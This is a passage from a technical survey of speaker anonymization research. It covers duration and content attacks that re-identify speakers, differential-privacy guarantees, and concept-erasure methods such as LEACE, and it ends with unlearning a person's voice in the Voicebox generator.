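With one utterance per speaker, this comparison was only a little better than guessing (an EER of about 39% on original speech), but with 60 utterances the EER fell to 2.5%. Using only overall speaking rate gave an EER of 11.8%, so people differ in how they time particular sounds as well as in how fast they talk. The attack also worked on the output of B3, which keeps the durations, with an EER of 7.0% for 60 utterances.

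In *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025) then trained a network on the full sequence of phones and their lengths. Its equal error rate (EER) against the anonymizer B3 was 30.0% with one utterance, 10.4% with four and 3.9% with eight. An attacker that used the full sound and had retrained on B3's output did only slightly better, at 22.9%, 5.4% and 2.0%. The challenge scores each test utterance separately, which makes anonymizers look much safer than they would be for someone who leaves several messages. The researchers helped the timing attack by supplying exact transcripts to locate the phones. The network also saw which phones occurred, so it could have learned from the words as well as the timing.

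A developer can change the timing. The anonymizer in *Private kNN-VC* (2025) swaps in frames from another speaker, as T8-2 does, but it can also alter durations. According to *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* (2025), it mixes the actual duration of a phone, $d$, with a predicted one, $\hat{d}$:

$$d' = w\,\hat{d} + (1-w)\,d.$$

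The method can also limit how many variants of each phone are available as replacements. This protected speakers more than altering the durations did, which suggests that individual pronunciation reveals more about who is speaking than timing does.

Tomashenko and colleagues also attacked a system that transcribes speech and synthesises it again, so all the durations come from the synthesiser. With 60 utterances per speaker, the timing comparison still had a puzzlingly low EER of 26.3%. They suspected that the content of a book affects how people read it aloud.

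### The books behind LibriSpeech

In LibriSpeech, the audiobook corpus used for most of these scores, different speakers usually read different books. Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues noticed that two of its speakers remained easy to identify after B3, B4 and B5, although these systems work in different ways. One speaker was reading about religion and the other about cooking. In *You Are What You Say* (2025), they trained the language model BERT to recognise speakers from written transcripts alone. The model's EER was 33.7% for women and 36.3% for men, about the same as the original challenge attacker achieved on B5 using audio. For the reader of the religious text, it was 1.6%. For a third speaker, whose text only sometimes used military vocabulary, the attack did no better than guessing.

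Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, confirmed in January 2026 that the books were responsible. They transcribed each recording and synthesised it again, as T8-1 does, so that only the words survived. An attacker trained on this synthetic speech still reached an EER of 34.8%. They then restricted what the attacker could use, and repeated the tests on EdAcc, a corpus of spontaneous conversations between people with many different accents:

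| Attacker's input | LibriSpeech, original | LibriSpeech, resynthesised | EdAcc, original | EdAcc, resynthesised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spectrogram | 0.4% | 34.8% | 6.5% | 45.9% |
| Phones and durations | 23.7% | 34.5% | 39.0% | 45.0% |
| Phones alone | 30.4% | 32.3% | 42.1% | 48.5% |

In the original LibriSpeech recordings, durations helped the attacker identify speakers, and removing them raised the EER from 23.7% to 30.4%. After resynthesis, the attacker did slightly better without them. The remaining cue was the sequence of speech sounds, in other words the text. The most exposed speaker, with an individual EER of 7.9%, was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, an 1899 treatise. Speakers whose books contained an unusual mix of sounds also tended to be easier to identify.

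The same attack was much weaker on EdAcc. This may be partly because the attacker was trained only on audiobooks. When Franzreb and colleagues added conversations to its training data, the EER on resynthesised speech fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Spontaneous wording therefore still carries some of the speaker's identity, but far less than the LibriSpeech results suggest.

The 2024 timing study reported an EER of 48.2% for transcribed and resynthesised LibriSpeech, which looks like almost perfect privacy. Franzreb and colleagues reported 34.8% and attribute the gap to the size of the recognition network, since the challenge attacker has half as many channels as theirs. The two studies also used different transcription and synthesis programs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It still casts doubt on the 49.5% that T8-1 scored against the smaller attacker in the 2024 challenge.

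An evaluation on LibriSpeech can therefore penalise an anonymizer for preserving the words, which it is supposed to do. The same problem affects comparisons between streams, because any probe or attack that can detect the sequence of sounds may be recognising the book rather than the speaker.

### Recognising people from their conversations

Outside audiobooks, people choose their own words, and those choices can identify them even when the subject changes. *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith, 2023) tests this with transcripts of telephone calls between strangers, each about an assigned topic. Programs that identify who wrote a text did surprisingly well on some of these transcripts, but much worse when the researchers controlled for topic.

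A follow-up study, *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues, 2025), used pairs of transcripts in which topic was misleading. Two calls by the same person were about different topics, and two calls by different people were about the same topic. A model that compares meaning did worse than the 50% expected by chance. LUAR, which learned to recognise authors from Reddit comments and also picks up style, scored the same-speaker pair higher 67% to 74% of the time, depending on who or what had transcribed the calls.

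Transcription errors made little difference. Hiding the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, about 60% of all words, even improved LUAR's results, so filler words and small grammatical words carry much of the signal. But some of the signal was again an artefact of the data. When the researchers replaced every word with the same word, the models still scored about 67%, because they could use the length of each utterance. This fell to about 57% with a transcription convention that splits utterances differently.

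Longer recordings make the problem worse. Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-Form Audio*, replaced the voices in such calls and found that an attacker using only the words identified speakers better when it had more utterances. Rewriting the transcripts with a language model before synthesising the speech reduced the attacker's performance to about chance. The attacker had not trained on rewritten speech, so one that had might do better.

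The rewriting also changed what people said. On two measures of similarity in meaning, where identical transcripts score 1, the rewritten calls scored between 0.58 and 0.74. Rewrites by models too small to follow the instructions scored around 0.5. GPT-5, which preserved the meaning best, cut the average utterance from 9.4 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 5.6. Milder editing seems insufficient to hide who is speaking. *Author attribution as a privacy adversary*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, found that masking names gave no meaningful protection, while paraphrasing more than halved the attacker's performance on conversations.

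A company that wants to know why customers call may need only a paraphrase of what they said. But a witness statement or a recording of someone with a speech disorder may be kept for the exact words and the way the person says them. Those features also carry the speaker's identity, so even a better encoder could not remove all of the identity and keep all of the content.

### A guarantee that assumes a clean split

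Some systems offer a mathematical guarantee instead of a test score. Ngong, D'Iorio and colleagues (2026), in *DP-VOXLET*, use *differential privacy*, a method that adds calibrated random noise to limit what any attacker can learn. Their system divides an utterance into a speaker embedding $S$ and content $C$. It shortens $S$ if its length exceeds a limit $U$, adds random noise, and leaves $C$ alone:

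$$\hat{S} = S + \text{noise}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{U}{\mu}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each dimension, and a smaller $\mu$ means more noise and stronger privacy. According to their theorem, an attacker who wrongly accepts a share $\alpha$ of the different-speaker pairs must miss at least

$$G_\mu(\alpha) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\right)$$

of the same-speaker pairs, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting the two error rates equal gives a minimum EER of $\Phi(-\mu/2)$ for any attacker, however powerful.

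The theorem requires that the content $C$ contain no information about the speaker, so that nobody who sees it can do better than chance at deciding whether a given person said it. Ngong and colleagues call this assumption "impossible to prove" and accept that the guarantee weakens if the assumption fails, but they consider the leakage minimal in practice.

Their measurements suggest otherwise. The table compares the EERs they obtained on LibriSpeech with the minimum calculated from the formula. It also includes a more cautious minimum, $\Phi(-\mu)$, because two embeddings of length $U$ that point in opposite directions are $2U$ apart, so the noise may be only half as strong as the guarantee needs.

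| $\mu$ | Minimum EER | Cautious minimum | Measured EER |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 37.3% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 30.9% | 36.8% |
| 0.2 | 46.0% | 42.1% | 39.2% |
| 0.1 | 48.0% | 46.0% | 41.2% |

At the two strongest privacy settings, the attacker beat even the cautious minimum. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the gap. But at $\mu = 0.1$ the noise in each dimension is ten times the embedding's maximum length, so the embedding retains almost nothing of the original speaker. The most likely remaining source of identity is the content. On LibriSpeech the assumption fails even for a perfect encoder, because the text itself helps identify the reader.

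Extending the guarantee to the content would require adding noise to the content too. An earlier system by Shamsabadi and colleagues perturbs all the features of an utterance. According to Ngong and colleagues, this damages the content, and the system's highest EER on LibriSpeech, against a different attacker, was below 20%.

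## Finding and deleting the directions that carry speaker identity

The systems described so far hide a speaker by retraining networks, restricting what passes through them or adding noise. A method that takes less computation leaves the network unchanged and edits its representations with simple arithmetic. It depends on the network encoding the speaker's identity along some directions of the representation and the speech sounds along others. A *subspace* is a set of such directions, and a linear operation can delete it by setting the representation's component along each direction to zero. If all of a speaker's identity lay in a small subspace, identity would have a definite location, and a developer who found that subspace could remove the identity with little computation.

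### Averaging out the words

Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, found speaker directions by averaging each speaker's representations. They used networks trained on unlabelled recordings to predict the next moments of speech. These networks compute one representation, or frame, for every 10 milliseconds. Each frame reflects both the speaker and the sound. But over eight minutes of reading, everyone produces a similar mixture of sounds, so a speaker's average frame depends much less on the words.

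Forty speakers give 40 average frames. A standard technique, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction in which these averages differ most, then the direction of greatest remaining difference at right angles to the first, and so on. To delete a direction $v$ of length 1 from a frame $z$, one subtracts the frame's component along it:

$$z' = z - (z^\top v)\,v.$$

If $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $z = (5, 5)$, the component of $z$ along $v$ is 7. Subtracting $7v$ from $z$ gives the edited frame $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $v$.

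Applying the same procedure to the average frame of each of 39 phones gives directions that distinguish speech sounds. In the largest network, the similarity between a leading speaker direction and the nearest phone direction averaged 0.13, on a scale where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. Random directions in a space of 512 dimensions would score about 0.1, so the two sets are almost unrelated. However, two of the strongest directions separated men from women and also carried phonetic information.

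Liu and colleagues then deleted all 40 speaker directions and trained linear probes on single frames. The error rate for identifying the speaker rose from 0.45% to 82.3%, while the error rate for identifying the phone hardly changed, from 25.2% to 25.4%. The speaker probe was still right about seven times as often as random guessing.

The method worked less well on speakers whose data had not been used to define the subspace. The researchers estimated new directions from 251 other people, deleted the 57 strongest, and tested the result on the original 40 speakers. The probe's error was 65.5%, so it still assigned about a third of the frames to the right person. Each frame covers a hundredth of a second, and an attacker with a longer recording could combine evidence from many frames. Subtracting each utterance's average from its frames is simpler, needs no subspace, and hid these speakers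 slightly better, with an error of 69.0%.

Deleting these directions made speech sounds easier to compare across voices. In one test, a program has to decide whether a short sequence such as "aba", spoken by one person, matches another person's "aba" or "apa". Its error fell from 4.1% to 3.8%. Deleting more than about 50 directions caused the error to start rising again and made the speakers only slightly harder to identify than deleting 50 did.

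### Do speech networks generally separate voices from sounds?

Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, extended the comparison to six networks, including HuBERT and WavLM. When they deleted the speaker directions one at a time, strongest first, most of the variation between the average phones survived in all six networks. In an untrained copy of one network, with random weights, the strongest speaker and phone directions lay close together, so training had separated them. But an untrained HuBERT already separated them fairly well in its last layers, though less than the trained version.

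The separation also appears in languages other than English. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) examined networks trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese and tested them on those languages and Thai. Speaker and phone directions were largely at right angles in every combination of training and test language. Speaker and tone directions were somewhat less separate. Tones are pitch changes that distinguish words, and pitch also helps identify a speaker.

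Gubian and colleagues suspect that these networks encode properties along separate directions when the properties vary independently in speech. Their comparison of tones and phones fits this explanation. Certain tones and phones occur together most predictably in Thai, less so in Vietnamese, and least in Mandarin. The tone and phone directions also overlap most in Thai and least in Mandarin, with Vietnamese in between.

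Deleting the speaker directions does little harm to the words because they are at right angles to the directions that carry the words. Even with this separation, some of the speaker's identity could lie outside the speaker directions.

### Deriving LEACE

A linear classifier gives each speaker a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and chooses the speaker with the highest score. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that, after deletion, such a classifier can do no better than one that ignores its input if, and only if, every speaker has the same average representation. "Better" here means a lower average penalty in training, for any convex penalty. A penalty is convex if the penalty for an average of several scores is never higher than the average of their separate penalties. The penalties researchers normally use to train classifiers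 are convex.

Let $X$ be the representation, $Z$ the speaker, $A$ and $b$ the classifier's weights and constants, and $L$ the penalty. Because of convexity, replacing each speaker's frames with their average cannot increase the expected penalty. If all those averages equal the same vector $m$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L(AX+b,\,Z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[L(A\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z]+b,\,Z)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[L(Am+b,\,Z)].$$

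The right-hand side is the penalty of a classifier that gives the same output for every frame. Conversely, if the averages differ, shifting the weights slightly towards their difference lowers the penalty.

This condition is easy to express as a covariance. Let $Z_j$ be 1 when speaker $j$ is talking and 0 otherwise. For each number $X_i$ in the representation,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j]-\mathbb{E}[X_i]\bigr).$$

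All speakers therefore have the same average representation exactly when the table of these covariances, $\Sigma_{XZ}$, is all zeros. Multiplying the representation by a matrix $P$ changes the table to $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}$, so $P$ has to delete every direction that appears as a column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$. For $k$ speakers, there are at most $k-1$ independent directions to delete.

Many matrices satisfy this requirement, including one that turns every representation into zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the one that changes the representation least, measured by the mean squared change. It first *whitens* the data, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions and no direction predicts another. In these coordinates the cheapest solution is an ordinary projection that deletes the speaker directions and keeps the rest. LEACE then reverses the whitening.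 If $W$ is the whitening matrix and $\Pi$ the projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, the complete operation is

$$r(x) = x - W^{-1}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

A two-dimensional example shows what whitening achieves. Two speakers, labelled $z=+1$ and $z=-1$, talk equally often. A frame is $x = z\,(1,0) + \text{noise}$, where the noise averages zero, and the frames have the covariance matrix

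$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The speakers' averages are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so only the first number distinguishes them. Setting $x_1$ to zero would make the averages equal, at a mean squared change of 2. With $c = (1,0)$, the covariance between frame and label, the LEACE formula becomes

$$r(x) = x - c\,\frac{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c} = \begin{pmatrix} x_1\\ x_2\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} x_1-\tfrac{1}{2}x_2\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{2}x_2\\ x_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

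The second number, $x_2$, has the same average for both speakers but is correlated with the first, $x_1$, so LEACE replaces $x_1$ with its best linear estimate from $x_2$, which is $x_2/2$. The mean squared change is now $2 - 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5$.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies that the language model BERT had converted into vectors. Afterward, linear classifiers could only guess the person's gender, but their accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In another experiment, they erased grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, from one layer at a time and had BERT predict missing words. LEACE deleted 17 directions, whereas an older method that repeatedly trains classifiers and deletes their directions removed 360 and still left some of the information. Erasing the categories at layer 11 harmed BERT's predictions most,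 although probes detected them best in earlier layers.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee applies only to the distribution LEACE was fitted on. Suppose we add a third speaker to the example, with the same noise but an average frame of $(0,3)$. LEACE maps that average to $(1.5, 3)$ and both of the first two speakers' averages to $(0,0)$. If the noise is normally distributed, a linear classifier can tell the third speaker from either of the others about 86% of the time. This is because LEACE deleted only the direction in which the first two speakers' averages differed, and the third speaker's average differs from theirs in another direction.

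Sampling error is a separate problem, since the averages are estimated from a limited number of examples. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the squared difference that remains between the true averages grows in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of examples. More recordings of the same speakers shrink this error, but they cannot reveal a direction in which only other people differ.

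To delete one chosen speaker, a developer could label each frame "this woman" or "anyone else" and apply LEACE, which would delete a single direction. The woman's average would then equal the combined average of all the others, so no linear yes-or-no detector could find her. But matching averages is not enough to hide her from a system that recognises everyone else, because the other speakers would still differ from one another. If her frames lie near 0 along some remaining direction and those of two other speakers lie near −4 and 4, a linear classifier with three possible answers can identify the other two and assign the frames between them to her.

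### Four measures of a subspace

A probe can mislead a researcher about where information is located. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) showed this with gender in BERT in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. They trained a linear classifier and used its weights to define a gender subspace. A probe identified gender 99.3% of the time from this subspace alone, but also 98.7% of the time from everything outside it. LEACE, a concept-erasure method, found a subspace from which gender was just as easy to read, but deleting it reduced accuracy to 58.6%, close to the 53.5% that comes from always choosing the more common gender. BERT represents gender redundantly, so deleting a direction that identifies it almost perfectly can leave nearly all the information in place.

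To detect such cases, the researchers proposed four measures. For a speaker subspace in a speech network, these are:

- *Retention*, the accuracy of a probe that names the speaker from the subspace alone. Higher is better.
- *Leakage*, the accuracy of a probe that names the speaker from what is left after deleting the subspace. Lower is better.
- *Purity*, the error rate of a probe that names the phone from the subspace alone. Higher is better, because the subspace should contain nothing but speaker identity.
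- *Interference*, the error rate of a probe that names the phone from what is left. Lower is better.

They applied these measures to layer 11 of HuBERT, which represents each frame with 768 numbers. Forty speakers served to estimate the subspace, and a different 40 served to train and test the probes. The comparison covered five ways of finding speaker directions:

- *Logistic regression* uses the weights of a trained linear classifier.
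- *Linear discriminant analysis* looks for directions in which speakers differ a lot compared with the variation within each speaker.
- *Centroid PCA* is the averaging method of Liu, Tang and Goldwater.
- The *covariance* method uses the columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ without whitening.
- LEACE adds the whitening.

| Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best possible score | 79.9% | 2.7% | 92.2% | 12.2% |
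| Logistic regression | 47.3% | 63.0% | 73.8% | 12.4% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 48.8% | 63.6% | 88.3% | 12.4% |
| Centroid PCA | 18.1% | 54.3% | 38.7% | 12.5% |
| Covariance | 18.0% | 54.4% | 39.4% | 12.5% |
| LEACE | 48.9% | 54.4% | 88.3% | 12.5% |
| Random directions | 7.5% | 77.4% | 42.3% | 12.4% |

No method hid the new speakers. Even after the best deletions, a probe identified the right person from a single frame more than half the time, compared with 2.7% by guessing. Centroid PCA, the covariance method and LEACE leak almost the same amount of speaker information because they delete nearly the same directions. They differ in what they count as the subspace's content, and LEACE's version contains much more speaker information and far less phone information. Every method preserved the words, with phone errors within 0.3 percentage points of the best possible score.

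The researchers also checked the other layers of HuBERT with LEACE. The early layers had higher retention but also higher leakage, so none of them had a compact subspace that contained the identity of new speakers.

### Speakers outside the fitted group

Naowarat and colleagues suspected that the subspace fitted the first 40 speakers too closely. When they estimated it from the same 40 speakers that the probes classified, leakage fell to 2.7%, no better than guessing, and the other scores came close to their best values. So a linear deletion can hide a known group of people almost perfectly from a linear probe. The fitting and test frames came from the same collection of recordings, so the experiment does not show whether the deletion would still work for these people on another day or with a different microphone.

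The researchers then estimated the subspace from 1,172 other speakers, nearly 30 times as many as before. With 40 directions, leakage for the new speakers fell only from 54.4% to 39.7%. Deleting more directions helped, but the cost to the phones grew:

| Directions deleted | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 89.0% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 83.9% | 12.6% |
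| 200 | 73.8% | 15.4% | 73.5% | 13.2% |
| 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 36.6% |

Bringing leakage close to chance required deleting 700 of the 768 directions, which tripled the phone error. The error rose slowly at first because HuBERT also represents phones redundantly. With 500 directions deleted, a probe could identify about 70% of the phones from the deleted part alone, yet a probe on the remaining 268 directions still identified 83%. An anonymizer could exploit this redundancy if some loss of accuracy were acceptable, though 6.9% leakage is still more than twice chance.

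HuBERT therefore has no small subspace that a developer could delete to remove a new speaker's identity. Naowarat and colleagues' explanation is that speakers form an open-ended class. English has a fixed set of phones, and all 39 occur in both the data used to find the subspace and the data used to test it. Any list of speakers, however, is only a sample, and each new speaker adds a category. The researchers expect the same difficulty with other open-ended classes, such as facial identities and the world's languages, but did not test either.

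The results for phones broadly support this explanation. The phone subspace that LEACE found had 82.6% retention, close to the best possible 87.8%, but its leakage was 29.6%, compared with 7.8% for guessing. Deletion works better on new data when the set of classes is fixed, but it is still incomplete.

Linear deletion therefore suits an anonymizer poorly, because an anonymizer has to hide speakers that the deletion was not fitted to. For a removal request, the developer can fit the deletion to recordings of the person concerned, so the success with fitted speakers is more relevant. But those experiments deleted what distinguished all 40 people and did not try to keep 39 of them recognisable. Neither study of speaker deletion turned the edited frames back into sound, so a listener might hear much less or much more change than a linear probe measured.

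### Readers that are not linear

A classifier that uses more than weighted sums can still tell speakers apart after LEACE has made their averages equal. Suppose that after erasure one speaker's frames lie at −1 and 1 and another's at −3 and 3. Both average zero, so LEACE has nothing left to remove, but checking whether the absolute value is greater than 2 identifies the speaker every time.

The gap can be very large in practice. He and colleagues converted photographs of celebrities into vectors with four image networks and used LEACE to erase attributes such as smiling or high cheekbones. They scored attackers, which try to recover the erased attribute, by the probability that they rank a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On photographs of other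 people, linear attackers scored between 0.54 and 0.55, and small neural networks scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

LEACE therefore resisted linear attackers much better here than it did for new speakers. This fits the explanation based on open-ended classes, since an attribute like smiling has the same two values for everyone. The nonlinear result is more worrying for speech, because the attackers that defeated voice anonymizers were deep networks, while the speaker studies used only linear probes and so give only lower limits on leakage.

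A second result by He and colleagues concerns erasing identity information that is correlated with information that has to stay. Suppose 90% of one caller's calls are complaints but only 10% of another's are, and one direction scores complaints as 1 and other calls as 0. The callers' average scores are then 0.9 and 0.1. An eraser can make the averages equal, while keeping each caller's complaints one point above their other calls, by lowering all of the first caller's scores by 0.8. The first caller's complaints now score 0.2 and the second's score 1, so anyone who knows that a call is a complaint can tell the callers apart. The first caller's complaints are also now hard to distinguish from the second caller's other calls, which score 0.

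The researchers proved that this conflict is unavoidable when both labels have two values and are correlated. If the representation keeps a linear signal for the task, no erasure can equalise the averages both overall and within each task group. On chest X-rays, they used LEACE to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, a treatment for a collapsed lung. A linear classifier's score for detecting the collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, yet an attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.771 for detecting the tube. The audiobooks in LibriSpeech create a similar correlation between speaker and words.

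### Erasing against every reader

One can also compute nonlinear features of the representation, such as squares and products, and delete the directions among them that reveal the speaker. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this blocks only classifiers that are linear in the chosen features. A classifier that computes different features can still identify the speaker.

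Their own method, Obliviator, tries to remove statistical dependence of every kind. It uses a measure called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which for $n$ examples is

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH).$$

The table $K$ records how similar each pair of representations is, $L$ records how similar their labels are, and $H$ subtracts averages. The value is high when examples with similar representations tend to share a label. With suitable similarity functions and unlimited data, it is zero only if the representation contains no information about the label. Obliviator uses this value to measure dependence, and trains a series of small networks that gradually lower the representation's dependence on the unwanted attribute while preserving its dependence on the original representation.

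Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on gender in biographies and race in tweets, using several nonlinear attackers and reporting the most accurate. Obliviator reduced the attackers' accuracy to close to that of guessing, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 percentage points above guessing. Erasure also removed useful information, most clearly in the biographies, where the accuracy of predicting a person's profession fell substantially as the last traces of gender disappeared. The loss was smaller on representations from newer language models, so some of it depends on how a particular model mixes the two kinds of information.

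Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the cost further. One network $e$ compresses the representation $x$ into an erased version $e(x)$. A second network $d$ has to rebuild $x$ from this version together with the attribute's value $c$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - d(e(x),c)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(e(x),c),$$

averaged over the examples, where $\lambda$ controls the strength of the erasure. Because the second network receives $c$ separately, the erased version can omit it and still contain everything else needed to rebuild the original. With attackers at about 56% accuracy on gender, roughly the rate of guessing, this method kept about 74% accuracy on profession. Obliviator kept 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels during erasure.

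Simai and colleagues proved that perfect reconstruction and complete independence together would make the attribute unreadable to any attacker while preserving all other information. The proof assumes that the information worth keeping is independent of the attribute, which is not true in the example of the two callers. Training on limited data may also fall short of the ideal result the proof describes.

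Changing $c$ converts a representation from one attribute value to another, much as a voice anonymizer changes a voice by swapping the speaker embedding. But $c$ has to come from a fixed list, and the erasure tests covered only gender and race, with two values each. Extending the method to speakers would require a way to describe people who weren't in the training data, and the quality of the erasure would depend on how complete that description was.

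Researchers disagree about how far nonlinear erasure can go. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), which uses learned projections to make the distributions of different groups match, called it largely an open problem. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can stop every nonlinear model from recovering the erased information without also destroying useful information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the speaker's identity in encrypted form, and a developer who cannot decode it has no way to find what to delete. Recent methods do not refute this conjecture, because they have beaten only the attacks that their developers tried.

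## Removing one person's voice from a speech generator

The erasure methods described so far limit what someone can read from a representation. Stopping strangers from cloning a person's voice is a different problem, because the strangers already have a recording and the generator is built to imitate any recording it receives. The two main remedies researchers have tried are training the generator to treat recordings of that person differently and editing its representations each time someone uploads one.

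### How VoiceBox copies a voice

Much of this research uses Voicebox, a speech generator from Meta. Le, Vyas and colleagues (*Voicebox*, 2023) trained it on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks without speaker labels. They blanked out part of each recording and had the network reconstruct the missing sound from the surrounding audio and the full transcript. The transcript supplies only the words, so the network has to infer the voice from the surrounding audio.

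For zero-shot cloning, the user supplies a transcribed voice sample, and VoiceBox generates a new sentence in the same voice by treating it as missing audio next to the sample.

The network fills a gap gradually, starting from random noise $x_0$. During training the missing speech $x_1$ is known, and the network receives a mixture of the two, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, for a random $t$ between 0 and 1. From this mixture, the text $y$ and the surrounding audio $a$, it has to predict the direction from noise to speech, $x_1 - x_0$. Leaving out a tiny constant, the loss is

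$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (x_1 - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t, t, y, a)\rVert^2,$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction. To generate speech, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps. Without a voice sample, the voice depends on the noise, so each attempt produces a different one.

### Why deleting the recordings does not help

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, trained their own copy of VoiceBox on 50,000 hours of speech from about 7,000 people. They measured imitation as the cosine similarity between the speaker embeddings of the sample and the generated speech. This similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. Pairs of real recordings averaged 0.66 for the same person and 0.09 for two different people. The model scored 0.649 when it imitated people who were not in its training data.

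The researchers then picked ten training speakers at random and retrained the whole model without them. The similarity of its speech to theirs fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. This reference model still imitated them about as closely as two real recordings of one person resemble each other.

Retraining fails as a standard here because the request concerns a general ability, which the model can learn from anyone's recordings. It works better when the aim is to remove the traces a person's recordings left in a model. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser on 100 people, five of whom they later wanted to remove. An attacker then used the representation at layer 6 to guess whether a speaker had been in the training data. On new recordings of the five, the attacker was right 75% of the time for the original recogniser but only 52% for one retrained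 without them. Retraining had removed a trace of the five speakers, and the retrained recogniser could still transcribe their speech.

### Teacher-Guided Unlearning

Kim and colleagues wanted their model to respond to a forgotten person's sample with a random voice that changes each time. A fixed change to the voice would be easier to undo. If the model always raised the pitch, for example, a user could lower it again.

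Training the model to replace the forgotten person's voice with a random stranger's would require recordings of strangers speaking that person's words with exactly the same timing, and no such recordings exist. The simpler of the researchers' two solutions, *Sample-Guided Unlearning* (SGU), joins a recording of the forgotten person to one of somebody else, blanks out the second recording and trains the model to restore it. This teaches the model to continue in a different voice. But the model has real audio on only one side of the gap, and the two speakers' rhythms may not match.

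*Teacher-Guided Unlearning* (TGU) uses the original model to create the missing examples. A frozen copy, the teacher, speaks the text $y$ without a voice sample, which produces speech $\bar{x}$ in a random voice. A second copy receives the forgotten person's audio $a_f$ and learns to produce $\bar{x}$ anyway:

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (\bar{x} - x_0) - v_{\theta'}(\bar{x}_t, t, y, a_f)\rVert^2, \qquad \bar{x}_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\bar{x}.$$

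The model trains on all other speakers with its original loss, $L_r$. The total loss is $0.2\,L_r + 0.8\,L_f$, and about a fifth of the training samples come from forgotten speakers.

This loss teaches the model to ignore the sample. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of the possible targets. The teacher never received the forgotten person's voice, so that average does not depend on it:

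$$v^*(\bar{x}_t, t, y, a_f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\bar{x} - x_0 \mid \bar{x}_t, t, y\,].$$

When given a voice sample from a forgotten speaker, the ideal model behaves as the original does without a sample. It has to keep using samples from other speakers because they still help.

The ten forgotten speakers had about 20 minutes of audio each, of which the researchers kept five for testing. Unlearning took 145,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original model. Kim and colleagues tested imitation of other people on speakers from LibriSpeech who were in neither group:

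| Method | Similarity, forgotten speakers | Similarity, others | Word errors, forgotten speakers | Word errors, others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Full retraining | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Further training on others | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Gradient reversal | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Divergence | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 5.2% |
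| SGU | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

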